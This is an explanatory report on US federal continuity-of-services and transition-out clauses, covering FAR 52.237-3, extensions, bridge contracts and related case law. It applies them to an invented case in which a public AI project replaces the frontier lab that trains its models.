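# Continuity-of-services and transition-out clauses for outgoing contractors

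## What does a contractor owe after losing the work?

Continuity-of-services and transition-out clauses oblige a contractor to help its replacement take over. They matter most when a government moves a service that has to keep running, such as the operation of a laboratory, to a different firm. The outgoing contractor, or incumbent, has the trained staff, many of the records and most of the practical know-how, so the government still depends on it for some weeks or months. US federal contracts usually deal with this through a standard continuity-of-services clause, which requires the incumbent to train its successor and cooperate in the handover for a limited, paid period. A public or joint international project would face the same dependence if it hired a frontier lab (a company that trains and runs the most capable AI models) and later wanted to replace it.

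Without a continuity-of-services or transition-out clause, the incumbent owes fairly little. It has to finish the work it promised, return government property and settle its accounts, but none of these duties requires it to teach a competitor anything.

### The parties, and how a contract ends

The parties are the agency that needs the work, the contracting officer who has the authority to sign, change and end the contract, the incumbent and, once the agency has chosen one, the successor, which may be another company or the government itself. Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which supplies standard numbered clauses. Regulators are rewriting the FAR, so clause numbers and wording may still change. Agencies already use interim replacement text, and the FAR Council, which issues the regulation, published formal proposals in June and September 2026, with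 a last set due before the end of the year, according to *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), a tracker that the law firm Wiley maintains.

Handover problems arise mainly in service contracts. Part 37 of the *FAR Overhaul*, the interim text, defines a service contract as one that directly engages a contractor's time and effort, chiefly to perform a task rather than supply an end item. A firm that has run a laboratory for five years, unlike one that builds trucks, has no finished product to deliver. It leaves the laboratory as it stands on the last day, and the people who know how the laboratory works may leave with the firm.

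The simplest way for a contract to end is to expire on its end date. Many contracts have a base period followed by options, which are further periods that only the government can choose to exercise. If the contracting officer lets an option lapse, the contract expires. Neither ending implies fault, and the incumbent can anticipate both.

A termination for convenience ends the contract early because that suits the government. The contracting officer must send written notice with the reason, the effective date and the share of the work that stops. Under Part 49 of the *FAR Overhaul*, the contractor must then generally stop the terminated work at once, cancel the related subcontracts, protect any property in which the government has an interest and deliver it if told to, and submit a proposal for settling the bill. There are nine such duties, and training a successor is not among them. The notice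 may carry special instructions, but the ordinary sequence serves to shut work down, which is a poor fit for work that someone else is supposed to carry on. (Contracts for commercial services follow separate termination rules, in Part 12.)

The government may terminate a contract for default when the contractor fails to perform or is expected to fail. For most failures other than a missed deadline, the contracting officer must first give the contractor at least ten days to fix the problem. After terminating a fixed-price contract for default, the government owes nothing for undelivered work and may buy similar services elsewhere and charge the contractor the extra cost. It may also take over completed supplies and manufacturing materials. Under Part 49, an officer acquiring materials for another contractor should first consider what difficulty that contractor might have in using them, since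 having the materials does not ensure that it can finish the work. Terminating a contractor that is hard to replace is more difficult because the officer must also weigh how urgently the government needs the work, how long another source would take and how essential the current contractor is to other programs.

How the contract ends affects the duty to help. On its face, the government-wide clause, *52.237-3 Continuity of Services*, deals only with services "upon contract expiration". The Office of Personnel Management, which buys life insurance for federal employees, has its own version, *2152.237-70 Continuity of services*. That version also covers termination, even when the insurer ends the contract because the office has failed to pay premiums on time. So federal drafters know how to cover an early or hostile ending, but they did not do so in the general clause.

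### Why cooperation has to be in the contract

During a contract, the agency has leverage over the contractor because it pays the invoices and decides whether to exercise the next option. It loses much of that leverage when it awards the next contract to another firm. A contractor with a lot of other federal work still has a reputation to protect, which probably restrains it. A contractor that depended mainly on the lost contract, or that earns most of its money from private customers, has less to lose.

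Cooperation also tends to mean helping a rival. The successor has just beaten the incumbent and may bid against it again in the next competition, so anything the incumbent teaches the successor gives away an advantage.

Bid protests offer some evidence of how officials see these incentives. A losing bidder can challenge an award at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. The protest triggers an automatic stay on the new contract, and the incumbent keeps the work and the revenue during the stay. Washington Technology's *Incumbents face new risks in filing bid protests under 2026 NDAA* (2025) described a feeling in the market, "whether true or not", that incumbents protest for this reason. Congress responded in Section 875 of the annual defense policy act for fiscal year 2026. The law firm Wiley's *FY2026 NDAA Aims to Bolster Commercial Acquisition, Reduce Bid Protests*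 explains that the section has the Defense Department set up procedures for withholding up to 5% of payments from an incumbent that protests while working under an extension or a bridge contract. A bridge contract is a short contract that keeps the incumbent working until a successor is ready. The incumbent forfeits the withheld money if GAO dismisses the protest because it lacks any reasonable legal or factual basis.

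Civilian rules have moved the same way, though more gently. Koses (2025), in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 33*, told contracting staff at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, that incumbents are not to use protests to delay a transition. The law firm Schwabe points out in *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* that the new language covers only protests with no reasonable prospect of success and leaves the rules on stays unchanged. Lawmakers and regulators took the motive to stall seriously enough to write rules against it, but none of this measures how often incumbents stall.

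The agency itself may also not know how the work is done, partly because of deliberate policy. Under Part 37, agencies are to buy services by result as far as practicable, using a work statement that describes the outcome and leaves the method to the contractor. They are also not to supervise a contractor's employees as though they were government staff, because that would sidestep civil service law. Both rules make sense while the contract runs, but together they can leave an agency, after five years, able to judge the quality of a service without knowing how the contractor produced it.

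Contracting officers insert the continuity-of-services clause only when the service is vital and they expect a difficult transition. Part 37 gives remote locations and staff with special security clearances as examples. An agency that doesn't foresee the difficulty before the contract is signed must later bargain for help with a firm that has little reason to offer a low price.

### The calendar of a handover

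A handover starts well before the old contract ends. The agency consults possible bidders, issues a solicitation (usually a request for proposals), evaluates the responses and announces an award. The successor's people then work alongside the incumbent's during a phase-in, and responsibility passes to the successor on an agreed date. During close-out, the incumbent returns property and settles the final bills with the agency.

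Jefferson Lab, a physics laboratory on a federally owned site in Virginia, went through these steps recently. A company runs it under a management and operating contract, the form the Department of Energy uses for most of its laboratories. According to the department's *Press Releases* page, it requested expressions of interest on April 15, 2025, requested proposals on July 29, and awarded the contract on March 31, 2026. The transition began the next day, and the new operator took over on June 1. The whole process took about thirteen and a half months, including two for the handover.

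That was the second attempt. The department had opened a first competition in February 2024 and planned to make an award in early March 2025, before the old contract expired in May. Virginia Business reported that the department cancelled the search in February 2025, saying that the process did not fit the new administration's priorities. Someone still had to run the laboratory for another year. Delays of this kind make the government more dependent on the incumbent, even though the incumbent did not cause them.

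The length of the phase-in varies. Jefferson Lab, which has about 759 employees and a budget of roughly $238 million a year according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Awards New Contract to Manage and Operate Thomas Jefferson National Accelerator Facility*, had two months. Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory in Illinois, had ninety days for about 2,100 staff and $614 million a year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Awards New Contract to Manage and Operate Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory* (2024). But Fermilab's handover was easier than a complete change of contractor, because the new operating company includes the University of Chicago and the Universities Research Association, which already ran the laboratory, according to Physics World's *US Department of Energy announces new Fermilab contractor*.

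Military health insurance transitions are among the longer ones, usually taking nine to twelve months, according to a GAO summary that GovForum reproduces. The incoming contractor has to prepare to deliver care through networks of civilian providers, whereas at a laboratory the site and machines stay in place. A transition seems to take longer when the successor has to build more for itself.

A protest can disrupt any of these schedules. Schwabe says a typical GAO protest takes more than 100 days, longer than Fermilab's entire transition. Close-out can also be slow. After a termination for convenience, a contractor on a cost-reimbursement contract currently has up to a year to submit its settlement proposal, though the rules proposed in June 2026 would cut that to 90 days.

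A contractor may not have to help a successor until many years after agreeing to do so. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* includes the continuity-of-services clause, so the operator that took over in January 2025 has already agreed to train its successor. With every possible extension, that contract would run to the end of 2044.

### Extension, substitution and transfer

"Continuity" can mean different things to a government whose contract is ending, and the incumbent's part in each is different.

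An *extension* keeps the same firm doing the same work for longer, without adding to its duties or training a successor. In August 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (2026), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, exercised the last option on the contract for running its Savannah River Site. The extension runs to September 30, 2027, at an estimated $2.3 billion. The agency cited workforce stability as a reason for extending the contract while it evaluates rival proposals.

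*Substitution* means replacing the old product with another firm's. The incumbent keeps its own system and switches it off once users have moved. GSA had to manage this kind of change for 221 agencies when it replaced its old telecommunications contracts with a new one. GAO's *Telecommunications* (2026) reports that the six agencies it examined finished more than three years after a revised deadline of September 2022, which had itself replaced a deadline of March 2020. GSA repeatedly extended the old contracts to keep services running. Between February and March 2025, the six agencies' monthly bills on the largest old contract rose from $13.4 million to $40.9 million, because vendors could raise prices during the extension and were retiring the old technology. Agencies most often blamed the delays on the new vendors' performance, the pandemic and old connections. A substitution can therefore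 run late without the incumbent refusing to help, and the delay can lead to an expensive extension of the old contract.

*Transfer* means that a different organisation takes over the operation while the machines keep running and the work in progress continues. Jefferson Lab and Fermilab are examples, with the reservation already made about Fermilab. Transfer demands the most from the incumbent, which has to explain how things work, open its records and perhaps let some of its people go to the successor. The standard clause is written with transfer in mind. Managing an extension or a substitution doesn't teach a government much about whether it could manage a transfer.

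### An invented example

In this invented case, several governments set up a joint public project and hire a frontier lab for five years to train AI models and deploy them on the project's own computers. The project reimburses the lab's costs of $1.2 billion a year and pays a 6% fee on top. The lab assigns 400 staff to the work. As the contract nears its end, the project holds a new competition, and a rival lab wins.

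The fee is $72 million a year, so over the full term the project pays $6 billion in costs and $360 million in fees. The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) lists two real government laboratories, Jefferson Lab and Lawrence Livermore, under a related arrangement called cost-plus-award-fee, in which the fee depends partly on how well the government thinks the operator has done. In the invented case, each month of delay brings the outgoing lab another $6 million in fees. That is a modest reason to stall, and probably a weaker one than the wish to keep its methods from a direct competitor.

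The project costs about twice as much to run as Fermilab, with less than a fifth of the people. It spends $3 million a year per person, about ten times as much as Fermilab. Most of the difference would presumably be computing, but having so few people for its budget also means that a few departures could do a lot of damage.

Suppose on the last day of the contract one large model is halfway through training and others are serving users. With an extension, the outgoing lab would continue both jobs. With a substitution, the rival would bring in its own finished model, the project would move its users to it, and the half-trained model could be abandoned. With a transfer, the rival's engineers would take over the same training run and deployed models, on computers the project owns. They would need the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, and the checkpoints, which are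 saved states from which a training run can resume. They would also need to know why the run is set up as it is, what has already gone wrong with it and which warnings they can ignore. The people who can answer those questions work for the outgoing lab.

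## What does the standard federal clause require?

The federal government usually uses FAR clause 52.237-3 to get an incumbent's staff to explain their work to a successor. The clause has four paragraphs and fewer than 300 words, and its current wording dates from January 1991.

### The text, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph (a) of *Continuity of Services* (1991) opens with the contractor's acknowledgement that the services are vital to the government, that they must continue without interruption and that a successor may carry them on once the contract expires. This acknowledgement imposes no duty, but it would make it harder for the contractor to argue later that a break in service did no real harm.

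The contractor then promises to provide phase-in training and to use its "best efforts and cooperation" to bring about an orderly and efficient transition. The clause doesn't define phase-in training, set a number of hours for it, or require anyone to check at the end whether the successor's staff can do the job.

Paragraph (b) sets more specific duties, most of which begin only when the contracting officer sends written notice. The contractor must then provide phase-in, phase-out services (practical help during the changeover) for up to 90 days after the contract expires. It must also negotiate in good faith with the successor on a plan that sets out what help the successor needs and how much. The plan must include a training program and a date for handing over each division of the work, and the contracting officer must approve it. At a physics laboratory, for example, the plan might transfer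 payroll in the first week and the accelerator in the tenth.

The 90 days begin when the contract expires, which may be later than the agency would like. If a contract expires on September 30, the officer can require these services until December 29. At Jefferson Lab, by contrast, the new operator had its two months of transition before it took charge. To have the successor's people on site before the old contract expires, an agency must either rely on the general promise of training and cooperation in paragraph (a), which sets no dates, or arrange the overlap separately. The clause also sets no deadline for the officer's notice. If the officer never sends it, the incumbent doesn't have to provide the 90 days of services or negotiate a plan.

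During the phase-in, phase-out period, the contractor must supply enough experienced people to keep the service at the required level of proficiency. This is probably the easiest duty in the clause to enforce, because service contracts normally contain performance standards that an agency can check the service against. But the test is how well the service runs, and it can run well even if the successor learns nothing. In the invented joint AI project, the outgoing lab could meet this requirement by keeping every deployed model working properly for 90 days, even if the rival's engineers did not know how to restart the training run after a failure. The project would have to base any complaint about that on the vaguer promise of training.

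Paragraph (c) requires the contractor to let "as many personnel as practicable" stay on the job to help the successor. The contractor must also disclose the necessary personnel records and allow the successor to interview these employees on site. If the successor selects some of them and they agree to move, the contractor must release them on a mutually agreeable date and negotiate the transfer of their earned fringe benefits.

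Under paragraph (d) the government reimburses the contractor's reasonable costs and pays a limited fee, so the incumbent doesn't have to help for free.

### When a contract contains the clause

These duties bind a contractor only if the clause is in its contract. To qualify for the clause under Part 37 of the *FAR Overhaul*, a service must be both vital and likely to be hard to transfer. The clause has to go into the solicitation, so the contracting officer must predict the difficulty of a transfer before knowing who will win the contract or who will later replace the winner.

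Part 37 gives two examples, remote locations and staff with special security clearances. Both concern work for which replacement staff are hard to find, rather than work that is hard to learn. But these are only examples, and an officer buying AI training and deployment could reasonably expect a difficult transition for other reasons. Staff on a sensitive government AI project might well need clearances anyway.

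An agency that forgot to include the clause would probably not get much help from a court. Since the Court of Claims decided the Christian case in 1963, courts have sometimes read a missing mandatory clause into a federal contract. They are unlikely to do this with the continuity-of-services clause, because officers have to include it only when they anticipate trouble, and a contractor could argue that the officer didn't anticipate any.

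### The clause in the FAR overhaul

The first stage of the FAR overhaul did not change the clause's text. Koses (2025), in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 37*, told GSA's contracting staff to use the new Part 37 from November 3, 2025, and listed 52.237-3 among the clauses whose text stayed the same. The instruction for using the clause moved from section 37.110 to 37.802-5(c). The Defense Department (DoD) switched to the new Part 37 on February 1, 2026.

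The overhaul also deleted section 37.111 of the old Part 37, which covered extending services. This change is smaller but may matter more in practice. Koses expected advice on the "strategic inclusion" of the continuity-of-services clause and the option to extend services to appear instead in the FAR Companion, a guide without regulatory force. Contracting officers who know the subject will lose nothing, but those who read only the regulation will no longer come across that advice.

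The second stage is formal rulemaking, in which the government publishes a proposal, takes public comments and issues a final rule. In June, OMB (2026), the White House's budget office, announced the first of three releases of proposals, and that release included Part 37. Comments were due by July 23, and the proposals set no date for final rules, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). At the start of December 2026, Wiley's tracker, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking*, still listed no final rule. For now, agencies are using the 1991 clause under the interim instructions.

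The FAR Council's proposed rule on Part 37, *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), would rewrite the clause's payment paragraph and replace "shall" with "must" throughout, which the Council does not intend as a change of meaning. The rule would keep the 90-day limit, the promise of best efforts and the reference to expiry. The Council says it reviewed every requirement that no statute demands and moved those that were beneficial but not essential from the regulation into guidance. It evidently kept this clause because it thought it essential, but it did not try to tighten the clause's central promises.

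The instruction for using the clause would also expressly apply it to commercial services. The FAR Council explains that many such instructions now don't mention commercial purchases, so each contracting officer decides whether the clause applies. The added words would remove an argument for omitting the clause when an agency buys a service that a company also sells to private customers, which could include access to an AI model.

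A new paragraph (e) covers lapses in appropriations, when Congress has not provided money and much of the government shuts down. If the government's time for exercising an option runs out during a lapse, the two sides may agree to extend that time, provided they do so within 30 days after the lapse ends. An incumbent that wanted to be finished with the work could therefore refuse. The paragraph oddly refers to "this option", although nothing else in the clause describes the 90 days of help as an option, and the words seem better suited to the separate option to extend services.

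The clause's number may also change, because the Council is considering a new series for all the overhauled clauses, with numbers that begin with 52.4 instead of 52.2. This clause would then presumably become 52.437-3.

### A laboratory's contract and a weapons plant's subcontract

Agencies sometimes adapt the clause very little. In Fermilab's contract with the Department of Energy, clause I.92, *Continuity of Services*, is the 1991 text word for word. It sets the same 90-day maximum and leaves the training undefined, as in any other service contract that includes the clause, and it doesn't mention the laboratory's particle accelerator. Other parts of the contract may well add to these duties. The contract could run until 2044, so unless the parties amend it, the 1991 wording could govern a handover more than fifty years after it was drafted.

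Subcontractors may hold much of the knowledge a successor needs, but the standard clause has no paragraph requiring the contractor to put the same duties into its subcontracts. The same proposed rule from the FAR Council does include such a paragraph in a clause that encourages bans on texting while driving. Some contractors choose to bind their subcontractors to continuity of services anyway.

The Pantex plant in Texas, where the United States assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons, has a standard form called *Continuity of Services*, under which the subcontractor owes its duties to the company that runs the plant. The posted form seems to contain a copying error. Paragraph (b) repeats paragraph (a), so the form lacks everything that belongs in (b), including the written notice, the 90 days, the transition plan and the requirement for enough experienced staff. Paragraph (d) still provides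 for reimbursing costs from "the agreed period" after expiry, but no other part of the form provides for agreeing on one.

A subcontractor that signed this form would still owe training, best efforts and access to its staff, but the company running the plant could not insist on a fixed period or a plan with dates. An individual subcontract may correct the mistake. But handover clauses are easy to neglect because nobody needs them until the contract is nearly over, so an error like this one can remain in a form for years without causing trouble.

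### Expiry and termination

The clause refers only to expiration, but an agency that terminated a contract early could still try to use it. The contractor's promise in paragraph (a) to use its best efforts toward an orderly transition has no date attached, and a transition can also follow a termination. The contractor would reply that the sentence just before that promise is about a successor taking over "upon contract expiration", and that the 90 days and the reimbursement in paragraphs (b) and (d) are also tied to expiration. The contractor's argument seems stronger, at least on the 90 days.

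It could also point to the life insurance clause that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) uses, *Continuity of services* (2005). That clause expressly covers termination as well as expiry, and it provides for a much longer period of help, up to 10 months.

OPM didn't carry the change through the whole clause. Paragraph (b) still counts the 10 months from when the contract "expires", while paragraph (d) pays for costs incurred after "contract termination". An insurer whose contract ended early could accept that it owed training and best efforts but dispute the 10 months. It would probably lose, since the clause as a whole plainly contemplates termination, but careful drafting would have avoided the dispute.

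The omission in the standard clause matters because a contractor terminated for default has a quarrel with the agency, and perhaps a lawsuit, and so has less reason to help than one that merely lost the competition when its contract expired. The government is therefore likely to need the clause most in the cases where it is weakest. An agency unhappy with a contractor near the end of its term may do better to let the contract expire than to terminate it.

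### A plan that needs two rivals to agree

Under paragraph (b), the incumbent and the successor have to work out the transition plan together, often just after competing for the contract. The incumbent has promised to negotiate in good faith, but it could do so and still not agree. It might sincerely think the successor is asking for too many of its engineers, or for training that would reveal its commercial methods.

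The clause does not provide a way to resolve a deadlock over the plan. It sets no deadline and supplies no default. The contracting officer can reject a plan but has no express power under the clause to write and impose one. The incumbent would still owe phase-in, phase-out services after receiving notice, since that duty doesn't formally depend on having a plan. Without one, though, no document would define those services or set the schedule for handing over each part of the work.

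The incumbent's contract also does not bind the successor, which never signed it. If the agency wants the successor to negotiate reasonably too, it has to put that duty in the successor's own contract. A successor has its own reasons to be difficult. For example, it might ask for an unrealistic amount of help so that it can blame the incumbent for a poor start.

Delay makes this harder because negotiations can't begin until there is a successor, and a bid protest can hold up the new contract for longer than the whole period of help that the clause provides. An agency could avoid some of this difficulty by having every bidder for the original contract submit an exit plan, and by updating the winner's plan each year while the contractor still wants the next option, though the standard clause requires neither step.

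### What counts as best efforts

"Best efforts" is a promise to try hard to achieve a result without guaranteeing it. The clause does not define the phrase, so a court or a board of contract appeals (a tribunal that hears disputes between agencies and contractors) would have to draw on how judges have read it in other agreements.

Federal contracting already uses the term "best efforts" in many cost-reimbursement contracts, where the contractor promises its best efforts to finish the work within an estimated cost. If it works diligently and the money runs out first, it may stop, and courts and boards don't treat that as a breach. On that reading, an incumbent that really tried to train its successor would have met its obligation even if the successor then failed.

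Bloor v. Falstaff, a private contract case decided in 1979 under New York law, shows what a promise of best efforts requires. A brewer had bought the Ballantine beer brand and promised its best efforts to keep sales high, because the seller was to receive a royalty on each barrel. Under new management, the brewer cut its spending on the brand, and sales collapsed. The federal appeals court accepted that the brewer didn't have to ruin itself for Ballantine, but held that it had breached the contract by putting its own profits above everything else without fairly considering the effect on sales. By the same reasoning, an incumbent contractor could probably keep some of its best engineers on other paying work, but it couldn't consider only its own interests and send nobody useful.

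Breaking a promise to use best efforts can also lead to large damages. In 1985, NASA promised to use its best efforts to launch ten satellites on the space shuttle for Hughes, a communications company. After the Challenger disaster the following year, the government stopped launching commercial satellites on the shuttle, and Hughes sued. In 2001, a federal appeals court upheld damages of about $103 million. The trial judge had based that figure on an estimate that NASA would have launched five of the ten satellites if it had kept its promise.

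Neither case concerned a handover, and in the NASA case the government had made the promise. Together they suggest that a court would take the words seriously but would need something to compare the contractor's conduct with. Judges can count barrels sold and satellites launched, but they would find it much harder to determine how well a successor would have understood a laboratory, or a half-finished training run, if the incumbent had tried harder to explain it.

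The phrase "as many personnel as practicable" has the same weakness. If the outgoing lab in the invented case left 40 of its 400 staff on the project to help, it could say that its other work needed the remaining 360. The project would have to prove that more was practicable, and the lab would hold most of the evidence. The OPM version calls for as many *experienced* personnel as practicable, but the equivalent sentence in the standard clause doesn't mention experience. The standard clause does require enough experienced people to maintain the service, but they may be too busy doing that to teach, and the people left free to help the successor may be the ones who know least.

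The incumbent also has some control over who leaves. The release date must be "mutually agreeable", but the clause doesn't specify whose agreement counts or what happens without it. Nor does it address whether the incumbent may offer its best employees a bonus to stay or hold them to noncompete agreements. An employee willing to move might therefore arrive late or not at all. Some limits on what the incumbent must disclose are more reasonable. The OPM version excuses an insurer from handing over personnel records where the law forbids it, and any contractor with staff in several countries could face similar privacy rules.

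OPM has a partial answer to the problem of measurement. Under *Continuity of services*, the insurer's profit for the transition depends on things OPM can observe: whether the insurer processes benefit claims accurately and on time, the number and validity of complaints OPM receives, whether the insurer's reports are timely and adequate, and how responsive it is to OPM, the people insured and Congress. OPM also considers the obstacles the insurer had to overcome, and it can pay an extra incentive for exceptional performance. Most of these measures concern service to customers, so here too an incumbent could do well on them while training its successor badly. But they give an insurer that has already lost the contract a financial reason to do the last months of work properly.

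## How long can the incumbent be kept on, and who pays?

Federal agencies have two standard ways to keep an incumbent on after its contract ends. Under the option to extend services (FAR clause 52.217-8), the government can require up to six more months of the ordinary work, in one extension or several, at the rates already in the contract. Under the continuity-of-services clause, the government can have the incumbent help its successor for up to 90 days, and pays the incumbent's reasonable costs plus a limited fee.

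The difference in price matters most to a contractor with fixed rates. Under the option, those rates can change only when the Secretary of Labor revises the prevailing labor rates, so the contractor absorbs any other increase in its costs. Under the continuity clause, the government reimburses the actual cost of the transition help. After an agency has invoked the option, the contractor therefore has a reason to argue that its work was really transition work.

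### The embassy guards in Cyprus

Arko Executive Services, a security company from Georgia, guarded the American embassy in Nicosia under a contract with a base year and four one-year options. The last option ran out on March 31, 2005. The State Department had invited offers for the next contract in November 2004, and Arko did not submit one. In February 2005 Arko asked whether the embassy would need it after March, and the contracting officer said he didn't expect so.

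By early March it was clear that no successor would be ready in time. The officer used the option to keep Arko on for April, and then for May. Arko kept guarding the embassy under protest. Wackenhut International won the new contract on April 26 and started on June 1, the day after Arko left.

Arko then claimed $184,010.10, arguing that it had spent those two months on phase-out work under the continuity clause. In *Arko Executive Services, Inc. v. The United States*, the trial judge, Allegra (2007), rejected the claim. Arko's guards had done the same job as before, and since they never overlapped with Wackenhut's, they had no successor to train. The steps the clause calls for were also missing. The officer had sent no notice under it, and there was no transition plan or arrangement for moving staff.

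On appeal, Arko argued that the government couldn't order work in a sixth year because the contract limited its total duration to five. It also argued that its prices applied only to particular years, so there was no contract rate for April and May 2005. In January 2009 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for most federal contract disputes, ruled for the government in *Arko Executive Services, Inc. v. United States* (Walker, 2009). The court read the five-year limit as covering only the yearly renewals and held that the previous year's rates carried over. Either of Arko's readings would have defeated the purpose of the option, which is to keep services going when the next award is late.

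Walker also calculated that the contract could have lasted five years, plus six months under the option and 90 days under the continuity clause. An agency with both clauses can therefore keep an incumbent for almost nine months after the last yearly option ends.

But the incumbent has little financial reason to train its successor in the first six of those months. The continuity clause reimburses only costs from the agreed period *after* the contract expires, and an extension postpones expiry. Unless the contract provides for training separately, a contractor on fixed rates probably has to pay for any training it does during the extension, so it would do better to wait for the 90 days after expiry.

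### Whether severance is a handover cost

When a contractor loses a contract, it may have to lay people off. ITT Federal Services had provided data support at a laboratory on Edwards Air Force Base in California for fifteen years under three consecutive fixed-price contracts. When the last one expired on March 31, 1992, ITT had about sixty people on the work and could not place six of them, either in its own business or with the successor. It paid those six severance and asked the Air Force to reimburse it.

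The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes over military contracts, refused because the six had left by the end of March, before the agreed phase-out month of April began. The Federal Circuit agreed with the result but gave a broader reason. Newman (1997), in *ITT Federal Services Corporation v. Widnall*, defined phase-in, phase-out operations as activities that assist the new contractor or the government with the transition. Severance doesn't help anyone take over the work, and ITT owed it because of its own company policy.

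Under the board's reasoning, a contractor could have recovered severance costs by dismissing people a few weeks later. Newman's definition prevents this. It would probably allow a bonus that keeps an engineer in place to teach the successor, since the successor benefits directly. A frontier lab might have to offer large bonuses like this to keep people on a project that is about to end, so a well-drafted contract would specify in advance whether the government will pay for them.

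ARCTEC Services recovered severance, though not as a phase-out cost. It worked for the Air Force at radar sites in Massachusetts, California and Alaska until September 2006, when BAE took over. ARCTEC's union agreements generally entitled employees to severance unless the successor hired them within a few weeks. ARCTEC paid about $570,000 in severance.

The contract had separate line items for phase-out costs, but the Air Force had left the amounts blank, to be negotiated when it asked for the help. The work statement did not mention severance. The Air Force had reimbursed earlier contractors for it, and both sides at first expected it to do so again. Then the Air Force's lawyers objected, and the contracting officer told ARCTEC to leave severance out.

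In April 2011 the Armed Services Board ruled for ARCTEC without deciding whether severance was a phase-out cost. In *ARCTEC Services*, Peacock relied instead on a clause that adjusts the contract price when the Labor Department makes a union agreement's pay and benefits mandatory for the work. ITT had no such clause. Because the board granted ARCTEC the money under the clause, it dismissed the phase-out claim as moot.

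The Air Force's accounting for the severance mattered because ARCTEC kept 75% of any savings below a target cost. On the figures before the board, the Air Force's method would have reduced ARCTEC's share by about $433,000, compared with about $28,000 under ARCTEC's method, which the board broadly accepted.

Those union agreements also gave ARCTEC a good reason to help its people move to BAE, because it avoided paying severance to each person BAE hired. A frontier lab would probably have the opposite incentive, because it would have other work for its best engineers and would lose something valuable if a rival hired them.

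### When the government may use the option

An agency that mishandles the option can lose its right to the contract's rates. Fluor Federal Solutions provided support services at four Navy installations around Jacksonville, Florida. On June 28, 2017, two days before the current contract year ended, the Navy exercised an option for another year. Fluor objected that the Navy had no right to do this but kept working under protest, as the contract's disputes clause required. The following June, near the end of the disputed year, the Navy invoked the option to extend services and kept Fluor for another six months.

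In 2019 the Armed Services Board held that the Navy's exercise of the year-long option was unenforceable, so the contract had legally expired on June 30, 2017. The Navy cited Arko to argue that it could still order the six-month extension because Fluor was working at the time. The board disagreed in August 2022. Witwer explained in *Fluor Federal Solutions, Inc* that a contractor may have to perform the extra work after its contract expires, but the government has to order that work before then, as it had in Arko.

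Fluor was therefore entitled to its costs and a reasonable profit for the six months, instead of the contract's rates. The board left the two sides to negotiate the amount. The Navy received its services throughout, but because of its mistake it lost the price protection that the option is meant to provide.

The government has to prove that it followed an option's terms exactly. Even contracting officers at a single agency sometimes fail to do this. A joint AI project might be more at risk if several governments had to approve each extension, because one late vote could delay the order past the expiry date.

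Judges have also disagreed about whether an agency can use the option before it has used up its yearly renewals. This matters to an agency that wants to replace an incumbent early and needs six more months of work rather than another year. *But It's Only Six Months* (Prairie and Robinson, 2013) compares the decisions. The Court of Federal Claims rejected the Army's use of the option for short leases on 67 vehicles in Afghanistan, partly because the contract still had nine months of its current year and another yearly option left. The Armed Services Board, however, allowed an agency to use it for short extensions when money was available only for short periods.

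The board has since repeated its view in an appeal by the contractor Mission1st, according to PubK Group, which reports on procurement law. The board's reading seems to me to fit the text better, since the clause does not limit the government's reasons for using it.

The narrower reading depended on a passage in section 37.111 of the old FAR, which described the option as a remedy for late awards. The FAR overhaul deleted that section, so that reading will probably be harder to defend for new contracts.

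### Bridge contracts

An agency that still has no successor when the six months run out, or that never included the option to extend services, has to negotiate a new deal with the incumbent, the only firm that can do the work immediately. This deal is a bridge contract, but officials disagree about whether the term also covers extensions under the option. GAO's *Agencies Need Better Information on the Use of Noncompetitive and Bridge Contracts* (2018) counts those extensions, while the Defense Department leaves them out unless they run past six months.

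Partly for this reason, nobody knows how many bridge contracts there are. Congress defined the term for the Defense Department in the defense policy act for fiscal year 2018, but no definition covers the whole government. The Congressional Research Service reported in *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards* (2026) that it cannot systematically identify bridge contracts in federal contract data. In 2015, GAO recommended that the White House's procurement policy office write a standard definition, but the office had not done so as of March 2025.

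The closest thing to a count of bridge contracts covers information technology at three large departments. From a random sample, GAO estimated that about 8% of the IT contracts and orders these departments awarded without competition in fiscal year 2016 were bridges, with a plausible range of 4% to 13%.

GAO has better evidence on how long bridges last. Its *Sole Source Contracting* (2015) reviewed 73 bridge contracts, which lasted eight months on average. When auditors examined 29 of them closely, they found an average of 21 months, and the longest ran for more than five and a half years. Much of that time had been hard to see because officials approved bridges one at a time, and the paperwork for each didn't show the others. The Army planned a 12-month bridge for computer support that ended up lasting 42 months. GAO chose the 29 partly for their value, so 21 months is not an estimate for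 bridge contracts in general.

The separate bridge contracts in that group of 29 were worth more than $225 million. GAO found that contracting officers generally based the prices on what they had paid before, though some prices rose. Competition for the next contract sometimes brought savings. GAO's evidence that bridges run long is therefore stronger than its evidence that incumbents overcharge for them.

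Prices can rise sharply when the contract doesn't hold them down, however, as GAO found with GSA's extended telecommunications contracts.

Agencies cause most of these delays. In the 15 technology bridges that GAO studied for its 2018 report, the main problem was poor planning, such as program offices delivering paperwork late. But an incumbent can add to the delay. The Indian Health Service extended a support contract by six months, then awarded the incumbent a four-month bridge worth about $1.6 million. When the agency then chose a different firm, the incumbent protested. Partly because of the protest, the agency extended the bridge by six months. After GAO dismissed the protest, the agency bought two more months for transition work. Altogether, the bridges and extensions lasted 18 months and cost about $4.7 million.

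### A bonus for an exceptional handover

OPM, the federal personnel office, offers its life insurer more than the standard clause does. Under *2137.102 Policy*, the insurer recovers its reasonable phase-in and phase-out costs and continues to earn its service charge (its profit) at up to the final year's rate. It can also earn a bonus of up to the same amount for an exceptional transition.

If the insurer earned a $12 million service charge in its final year and the transition took the full ten months the rules allow, it could earn up to $10 million in service charge and up to $10 million more as a bonus. An insurer that has already lost the contract could thus double its profit by performing well on OPM's measures in the last months.

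The policy makes an exception when the contract ended because OPM failed to pay premiums on time. OPM's contract clause covers that situation too, so an unpaid insurer might have grounds to dispute whether it had to continue.

### Ninety days in the invented case

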